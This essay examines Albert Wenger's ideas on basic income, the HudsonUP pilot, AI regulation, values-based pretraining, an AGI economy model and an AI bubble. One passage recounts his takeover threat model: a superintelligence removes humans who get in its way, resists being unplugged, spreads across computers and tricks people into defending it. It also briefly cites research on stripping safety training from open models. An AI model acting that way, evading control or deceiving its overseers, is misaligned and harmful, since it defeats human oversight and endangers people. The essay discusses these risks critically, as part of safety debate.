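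The boom in AI data centres raises another objection, which McLean and Zingales didn't make in 2022. Technology companies are spending enormous sums on buildings, chips and power supplies, and they still want more. That spending alone doesn't refute Wenger, because he defines scarcity by need, and chatbots aren't a basic need like water. But he also writes that machine intelligence could ease the shortage of attention by producing knowledge faster. If he is right, chips and power stations limit how quickly the world can relieve the shortage he cares about most, and capital is a binding constraint again. He could reply that the world has plenty of capital but invests it in the wrong things, though that is a weaker claim than saying capital is no longer the constraint.

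### Who would pay for a basic income?

Zingales also complained that Wenger hadn't discussed how to finance a basic income. Wenger had done so in the 2019 speech, though not on the podcast. Paying every American would cost about $3.3 trillion a year, roughly as much as the federal government then collected. Wenger argued that this figure is misleading because many people would pay part of the money back in tax. He proposed a flat 35% tax on all income from the first dollar, with fewer deductions. Someone earning $20,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $7,000, a net gain of $5,000. At an income of about $34,000, the tax would equal the payment.

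He calculates that this brings the net cost down to about $1.5 trillion. He would save another $500 billion by abolishing food stamps and some other benefits and by changing Social Security. The last trillion could come from a mix of a carbon tax, a tax on financial transactions and a sales tax.

The government could also create some of the money. Commercial banks now create money when they make loans. Wenger would move to full-reserve banking, which would prevent this, and the government would instead put new money into everyone's account in equal shares. He put the amount at $500 billion a year, about as much as the American money supply had grown each year since 2008, and said that this growth had not caused inflation. He said this before the pandemic, when the money supply jumped. Prices later rose sharply, although economists disagree about how much the extra money contributed. He admitted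 that the change would make it harder for someone like him to get a mortgage on a second or third home. It would presumably also make it harder for small businesses to borrow.

These rough sums show that a basic income is possible if voters will accept the taxes, but not how people would respond. Someone who now pays no federal income tax would lose 35 cents of every dollar they earned, and Zingales worried that high taxes would discourage the people who were still working. Wenger says that trials, including one that the charity GiveDirectly runs in Kenya, show that the fear of people stopping work is unfounded. But donors pay for that trial, so it can't test what happens when workers have to pay for the scheme themselves.

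Zingales also doubted that most people would use their freedom to add to knowledge, since some professors slack off after getting tenure even though universities choose them very carefully. He expected many people to play video games instead. He would rather have universal health insurance first. Wenger replied that not everyone has to produce great work, as long as many more people get the chance to try. McLean found this more persuasive than the book.

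Wenger has said elsewhere that playing video games all day on a basic income would be fine too. That is true if the purpose of a basic income is freedom, but if the purpose is to get more people working on the climate and pandemics, it matters a great deal how many would play games instead.

### HudsonUP

Wenger reportedly co-founded a small trial of basic income in Hudson, a city of about 6,000 people north of New York. *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot*, the trial's final report by Hamilton, deCamara and Ford (2026), credits organizations rather than individual founders, so it doesn't establish his role. Two foundations, Eutopia and Spark of Hudson, funded the trial. *There's a history of judgment when it comes to people in poverty*, a PBS report by Green, also mentions Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate who had campaigned for a basic income.

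HudsonUP pays 128 people $500 a month for five years, or about $3.8 million altogether. The first 25 started in 2020, another 50 in 2021 and the last 53 in 2022, so some payments continue until 2027. The organizers chose people by a weighted lottery among adults with incomes at or below the local median. The program is not universal, and it pays half what Wenger proposes.

Researchers surveyed and interviewed recipients twice a year. Only 55 of the 128 agreed to take part, and 22 replied to the last survey, in summer 2025. There was no comparison group.

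The Jain Family Institute's *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot releases year one report* announced that employment had risen from 29% to 63% in the first year. In the final report, employment in the first group peaked at 85.7% in 2023, or six of the only seven people who answered that year's survey, and then settled in the mid-60s. The starting point was also January 2021, during the pandemic, when many people were out of work and likely to find jobs again anyway. In the third group, employment fell from 85.7% to the mid-50s.

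Other results were mixed. General health in the first group improved, but its score for psychological distress was slightly worse at the end than at the start. Most respondents still couldn't cover a $400 emergency. Thirteen people went back to education, and five of them finished a qualification. In interviews, recipients said the money had helped them through layoffs, lost income during the pandemic and the months after having a baby. One person who lost a hotel job could take the time to find the right new job, which is the kind of freedom Wenger has in mind.

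Hamilton and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the changes to the payments alone, but they also write that the results debunk the concern that free money discourages work. That claim is much too strong for a trial like this. The trial could have revealed nearly everyone giving up their job, but it can't detect a modest fall in work or show whether people contributed more to the knowledge loop. The interviews are more useful, because they show what people did with the money and why.

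The trial also bears on Wenger's claim about capital. Between 2013 and 2023, Hudson gained 383 single-family homes and lost 333 duplexes and triplexes, where poorer tenants could afford to live. Many homes became second homes or holiday lets. The city had plenty of buildings, but $500 a month could not keep up with rising rents. If everyone in Hudson had received the money, tenants would have had more to spend on the same few flats, and landlords could have taken some of it by raising rents.

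## What does he write on his blog, and what has he said about AI?

Wenger worked out much of *The World After Capital* in public on his blog, Continuations, which he has written since at least 2012. Two of its series, Tech Tuesdays and Uncertainty Wednesdays, each ran for several years. How often he posts varies. The listing site upcarta has ten posts from April to December 2023, though it may have missed some. Around the end of 2024 he admitted to being in "a writing rut" and started a weekly series, Philosophy Mondays, to get out of it. He promised his own musings and said he considered philosophy in impenetrable language useless.

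### Thinking About AI

In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wenger wrote a series of posts called *Thinking About AI*. He began by saying that people who still dismissed language models as a parlor trick had moved the goal posts out of the stadium.

The second part, posted on Continuations, dealt with what he calls structural risks, such as biased algorithms. His main remedy was more AI, with more people able to use it. He wanted regulators to focus on preventing a few huge models from getting too much market power. He thought making companies publish their algorithms would do little unless they also published the data running through them.

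Wenger discussed human extinction in the third part of *Thinking About AI*, on 8 April. He argued that a superintelligence would have its own goals, and that in many scenarios people would get in the way and it would try to remove them. People couldn't outwit it or just unplug it. By the time anyone noticed the danger, it would have spread to many computers and defended them, perhaps by tricking people into building the defences for some other reason. Wenger took the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book he had to push himself to finish, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been blogging about the problem for two decades.

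Wenger didn't think this was bound to happen, and saw a good chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent. But he argued that any chance above zero was a reason for caution, as it is with asteroids. His argument is incomplete, because almost anything has some chance of ending the world. How much caution makes sense depends on how big the chance is, and he gave no estimate.

He said most people dismiss this risk, like the more extreme warnings about climate change, because both sound so huge and strange. In June he added a second parallel, in *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*. Climate campaigners had been warning people since the 1980s, but the oceans absorbed most of the heat, and the warnings came to look like false alarms. He feared the same would happen with AI if nothing terrible followed soon. The comparison explains how people could ignore a real danger, but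 it isn't evidence that this one is real, because nobody had a measurement for superintelligence comparable to scientists' measurements of the heat going into the oceans.

That spring, a petition called for a six-month pause in AI research, and Yudkowsky's article in Time called for shutting AI development down and threatening anyone who carried on. Wenger was glad that people were sounding the alarm but thought neither idea made much sense, because countries had failed to work together on more obvious threats. He also didn't want governments to control who could buy chips. Countries do sometimes cooperate, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but giving those up was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up advanced AI would be.

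Wenger wanted governments, or very rich people and companies, to pay for building a benign superintelligence. AI companies were training models on the web first and correcting them afterwards with human feedback. He compared this to letting a child grow up with no moral guidance and occasionally telling them off. He wanted the model to be trained on a large collection of moral reasoning before anything else.

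He also wanted to make civilization more resilient in general, partly by building many more, smaller chip factories. These would help after a war or an epidemic, but they would also make AI harder to control, because an agreement to limit it is easier to enforce when only a few factories can make the chips.

### Between Scylla and Charybdis

In November 2023, soon after the White House issued an executive order on AI, Wenger criticized both sides of the argument in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*. The title refers to the two sea monsters Odysseus had to sail between. Scylla stands for dismissing the risks of AI, and Charybdis for relying on government oversight to control them.

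His main example of Scylla was the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by Marc Andreessen, an early investor in del.icio.us. Andreessen argues in it that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Wenger is a technology optimist too, but he pointed to new research on the dangers. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues showed how language models could give more people access to pandemic agents, and Jeffrey Ladish and colleagues showed how cheaply someone could remove the safety training from a model whose weights are public. Andreessen's point about lives is a good one if AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Wenger thought the only consistent way to ignore the dangers was to accept a future without humans, which he loves humanity too much to do.

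He objected to oversight because it would have to keep growing. If the law let only regulated companies build powerful AI, the government would also have to stop everyone else from publishing open models. As chips and algorithms improved, it would have to decide who could have those too. Meanwhile, in his view, a few companies would control a technology that will eventually power everything, and their incentives don't fit well with safety. He said this was true of OpenAI too, even though it capped what investors could earn at the time.

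Yudkowsky could reply that a government with too much power is still better than extinction. That depends on how likely extinction is, so it matters here too that Wenger's April post gives no probability. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also wants stricter control, mentions "powerful lobbies" working against regulation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July 2024. If regulation mainly protected big companies from competition, as Wenger fears, they would have less reason to fight it. But a big company can fight a law and still benefit once it passes, because it can afford more lawyers than a startup.

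Wenger's proposed solution was to give up most privacy, the part of his book that had made McLean recoil. He argues that people's power to destroy will always grow faster than their power to rebuild, so others need to be able to find out about a bioweapon in someone's basement before it gets out. Aligned superintelligences would help them look. He denied that this requires a powerful state, giving the example of the small community where he grew up, where neighbours checked on anyone who hadn't left the house for a day.

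But neighbours who discover a bioweapon need someone with the power to take it away. Making dangerous work public also lets other people copy it. Wenger conceded that his proposal was unpopular and a long way off, and that society would first have to protect people much better from the consequences of disclosure.

He suggested milder rules for the short run. Companies would have to disclose what they trained a model on and what the training cost, and to offer an API, as he had proposed for big platforms in his book. Anyone selling, say, an AI therapy service would have to name the model behind it. He also asked for a temporary, voluntary pause on much larger open models, which he thought could work because so few organizations could afford to train them.

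Wenger had changed his mind about a pause. In April he had rejected a moratorium and recommended broader access to AI. By November he was writing that people like him, who had strongly favoured "permissionless innovation", should admit that open models were becoming dangerous. He didn't discuss one drawback of his pause. If only the open models stopped growing, the big closed ones would pull further ahead, and he was already worried about their market power.

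Wenger's next post on regulation, *Complex Regulation is Bad Regulation* (January 2024), is about Apple's control of its app store and doesn't mention AI. A new European law was supposed to loosen that control, but he thought Apple had found a way to follow the law's wording while defeating its purpose. He thought complex laws mostly help companies with large legal teams, and proposed three simple rights for users: to reach a service through an API, to install any software they like, and to get repairs and support from anyone. Under his proposal, manufacturers could cancel the warranty of anyone who used these rights.

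That bargain is fair for a phone, because the owner takes the risk, but it is much less suitable for the most dangerous uses of AI. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and uses it to make a virus puts everyone else at risk, and cancelling the warranty doesn't protect them.

### Machines as new humans

Early in *Philosophy Mondays*, a series on his blog Continuations, Wenger revealed that he had been writing rough drafts and asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to improve them. He enjoyed this and thought it made the posts better. He also believes that humans and machines should work out a philosophy for the future together.

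He had been thinking of machines as possible people for years. In *Preparing for Superintelligence*, written while his book was still a draft, he said that true general AI would mean "a new set of humans", whom he calls "neohumans" in the finished book. Wenger defines humans by their ability to create and use knowledge, so he would count a machine with that ability as human, even if its emotions or consciousness were nothing like ours.

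He accepts that he may be wrong and that the machines may lack something essential. But he would rather treat a machine as human by mistake than accidentally create a huge number of slaves. He also hopes that a future superintelligence will learn from how people now treat machines, each other and animals. In the book he calls industrial meat production humanity's biggest failure towards other species.

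This is a sensible way to think about the worst case, but the opposite mistake is also harmful. If people give rights to machines that have no feelings, whoever can make the most copies gains a great deal of power. Wenger's view is also awkward for his own arrangement with Claude, which he calls a collaboration even though Claude can't resign and Anthropic gets the money.

Wenger published Claude's definitions of language, reality and knowledge, which were close to his own, to show that the two could agree. He admitted that the conversation was full of his drafts and that Claude would probably have answered differently without them. He took this as a reason to build values into models more deeply.

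The day before, Wenger had proposed a way to do that in *Inner Alignment through Values-Based Pretraining*. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. A smaller program would first label that text, marking passages "bad" if someone in them uses knowledge to exploit others and "good" if someone uses it to help others flourish. Most of the rest would be neutral. This is a more practical version of his 2023 idea, because nobody has to write a separate moral library for the model to read first. He offered to help pay for credible attempts through Eutopia, which also helped fund the Hudson trial.

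A couple of weeks later, in *More Thoughts on Values in Pretraining*, he explained how to do this at scale. A large, expensive model would label thousands of passages on a five-step scale, people would check a sample, and a cheaper model would learn from these examples and label everything else. He expected that telling the finished model to use its power responsibly would then work better, because the instruction would connect to something it had learned throughout its training. He also suggested a cheap test with two small storytelling models, identical except that one had learned from stories labelled as funny or frightening. Researchers would tell both to avoid frightening stories and see which was easier to talk into telling one.

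This is a good experiment because the labels are the only difference between the two models, but it should include the opposite instruction. A model that understands the labels well enough to avoid frightening stories can probably also tell very frightening ones on request, and a model that has learned exactly what exploitation looks like might be better at exploiting people if asked. Wenger's fairly modest stated aim was to make it more likely that at least some superintelligences turn out well.

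His plan assumes that some values are right for everyone. In a later post in the series, *Philosophy Mondays: Universalism and Moral Progress*, he argues that there must be universal values for humans and AIs because, if all values were equally valid, nobody could replace bad ones with better ones. This shows why he wants universal values to exist, but not that they do. He promised to derive them from the existence of human knowledge. He also wrote that AI systems might soon start to improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion. He and his wife support the Valueslab, which brings philosophers and computer scientists together on such questions. One professor refused to have anything to do with it if there was "even a hint of universalism".

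### A model of an economy with AGI

By April 2026 Wenger had published an interactive model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most human work. He explains it in *Modeling The AGI Economy*. Optimists expect AI to make everything so cheap that nobody will need much money, while pessimists expect most people to lose their wages and depend on whoever owns the machines. Wenger thinks both outcomes are possible and that policy will determine which one happens.

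He used a general equilibrium model, which finds prices and wages that are consistent across all the markets in an economy. If AI makes shoes cheaper to produce, for example, their price should fall, but the model also accounts for shoemakers who lose their jobs and buy less of everything, and for shoe factory owners who have more to invest in machines.

Wenger's has four parts:

- **Production.** Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. The machines' share starts at 30% and rises over 40 periods to a level the user chooses. Another setting controls how easily machines can substitute for people.
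- **Competition.** A fixed number of identical firms compete, and the fewer there are, the further they can raise prices above costs.
- **Ownership.** There are ten groups of households, from poorest to richest, which own unequal amounts of capital. Richer groups save more of their income, and their savings become new capital.
- **Redistribution.** A negative income tax takes money from people with above-average incomes and gives it to those below.

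Competition can lower prices a lot. In the standard textbook version of this kind of market, if a 1% price rise reduces sales by 1%, two firms charge twice what the product costs to make, while thirty firms charge only about 3% above cost.

The formula for the tax is

income after tax = (1 − t) × income + t × average income

where t is the tax rate. Suppose the average income is $50,000 and the rate is 40%. Someone who earns $10,000 ends up with $26,000, and someone who earns $200,000 ends up with $140,000. This is the same as giving everyone $20,000 and taxing all income at 40%, so it closely resembles the basic income with a 35% flat tax that Wenger proposed in 2019.

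He describes four scenarios, all with a lot of automation, and gives the results in words:

| Scenario | Firms | Negative income tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dystopia | 2 | None | Output soars, but the poorest tenth can buy less than before |
| Competition Only | 30 | None | Prices fall sharply, but inequality keeps growing |
| Redistribution Only | 2 | 40% | Incomes are more equal, but prices stay high |
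| AI Utopia | Many | Moderate | Prices fall, inequality stays low and the poorest tenth can buy more |

In the dystopia, machines take over most tasks, so wages become a small part of the economy. The two firms keep most of the cost savings as profit. That profit goes to the owners of capital, who save much of it and own even more in the next period. In the utopia, the machines are just as good, but competition forces firms to pass the cost savings on to customers, and the tax gives everyone part of the owners' income.

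Wenger concludes that the model seems to support his intuition that a country needs both policies. The support is weak because he mostly built that conclusion into the model. It assumes that more firms mean lower prices, and the tax makes incomes more equal by definition. A more interesting result is that the poorest can end up worse off while output soars, but that depends on settings he didn't fit to any real economy. A government also can't simply choose to have 30 firms if only a few can afford to build the best AI.

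The model also doesn't explain why the machines' owners would agree to the tax. Wenger cites a 2025 paper by Saint-Paul that addresses this. In it, oligarchs choose between paying for a basic income and blocking AI so that they still have a middle class to sell to.

Claude surveyed the research and built the model. Wenger warns that it is "entirely vibe coded", meaning he described what he wanted and let the AI write the code, and that it may have bugs. He would like other AI agents to check it. He also lists what the model leaves out, including wider ownership of capital (perhaps through a national investment fund) and jobs that survive because customers prefer a human.

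The model also reflects a change in his case for a basic income. In 2019 he argued for it as a source of freedom, not as compensation for lost jobs. He now argues that without redistribution, the collapse of wages would leave most people unable to take part in the economy. He also puts more weight on who owns capital. He writes in his book that the world has enough capital, but in the dystopia there is more of it than ever and the poorest still lose out. McLean had raised a similar objection on the podcast.

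### Is AI in a bubble?

In *AI Bubble or Not?*, an essay that was online by June 2026, Wenger wrote that AI is probably in a bubble. He put the chance of a major correction at about 75%, possibly that year or the next. He saw about a 25% chance that AI would improve itself and become cheap enough to run for the investments to pay off in time.

He was an investor during the dot-com bubble and sees some of the same tricks now. The internet company AOL used to invest in startups that then spent 80% of the money on AOL advertising. That money came back to AOL as sales, which made its business look healthier than it was. He thinks the chipmaker Nvidia is in a similar position today, because its sales depend on its customers' ability to keep raising money to buy chips.

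The big difference, in his view, is that AI companies have no shortage of demand. People and AI agents use as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as the companies can supply. But the companies seem to sell tokens for less than they cost. Wenger repeats an estimate that Anthropic may lose thousands of dollars on some customers who pay $200 a month. He argues that the companies can't charge more because they compete with free open models and with large companies that can fund AI with profits from their other businesses.

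These two claims don't fit together well. If customers pay $200 for something that costs thousands, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much they would buy at full price. There may be a shortage of demand after all, hidden by the subsidy.

His odds also leave out some possibilities. For example, AI could become cheap enough to be profitable without improving itself. It could also improve itself and still ruin its investors, if competition passed all the benefits on to customers. This is roughly what happens in the utopia in his own model, where competition benefits nearly everyone except the firms' owners.

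Wenger thought the crash might start in private lending, where several large funds were already limiting withdrawals, or when AI companies sold shares to the public and had to reveal their losses. The second idea is now easier to check because Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, was public by late October 2026, according to the blog that published *The Power of a Wrong Prediction* (2026).

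Wenger doesn't expect a crash to stop AI. Amazon and Google survived the dot-com bust, and he thinks AI would get cheaper as failed companies sold their equipment. He has also become more confident that big advances are close. In 2023 he wrote that superintelligence would come sooner than people had thought, and by 2026 he wrote that a steep takeoff could begin "at any moment".

Wenger has a financial interest in AI, since Union Square Ventures invests in AI companies and hired Mignano to make more such investments. The 2023 post on AI safety, the post on the AGI model and the bubble essay don't mention the firm's holdings. Neither does a Continuations post about coding tools that was online by May 2026. In that post, he predicts that AI agents will hide program code from programmers, as compilers once hid machine code, and that people will need new tools for describing what they want and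 checking that they got it. He ends with something close to a venture capitalist's invitation to pitch, saying he is excited to hear about projects that do this.

Wenger's regular readers know he is an investor. Some of his proposals would help the sort of companies he invests in, since startups would benefit from guaranteed API access and from limits on the market power of the biggest AI companies. He also predicts in the bubble essay that if running AI becomes very cheap, the value will move from the models to the businesses around them. None of this means he is insincere, since he argued for API access long before the AI boom, and his warning that AI companies are overvalued hardly promotes them. But readers who want to judge his advice should know which AI companies his firm has stakes in, and these posts don't include that information.
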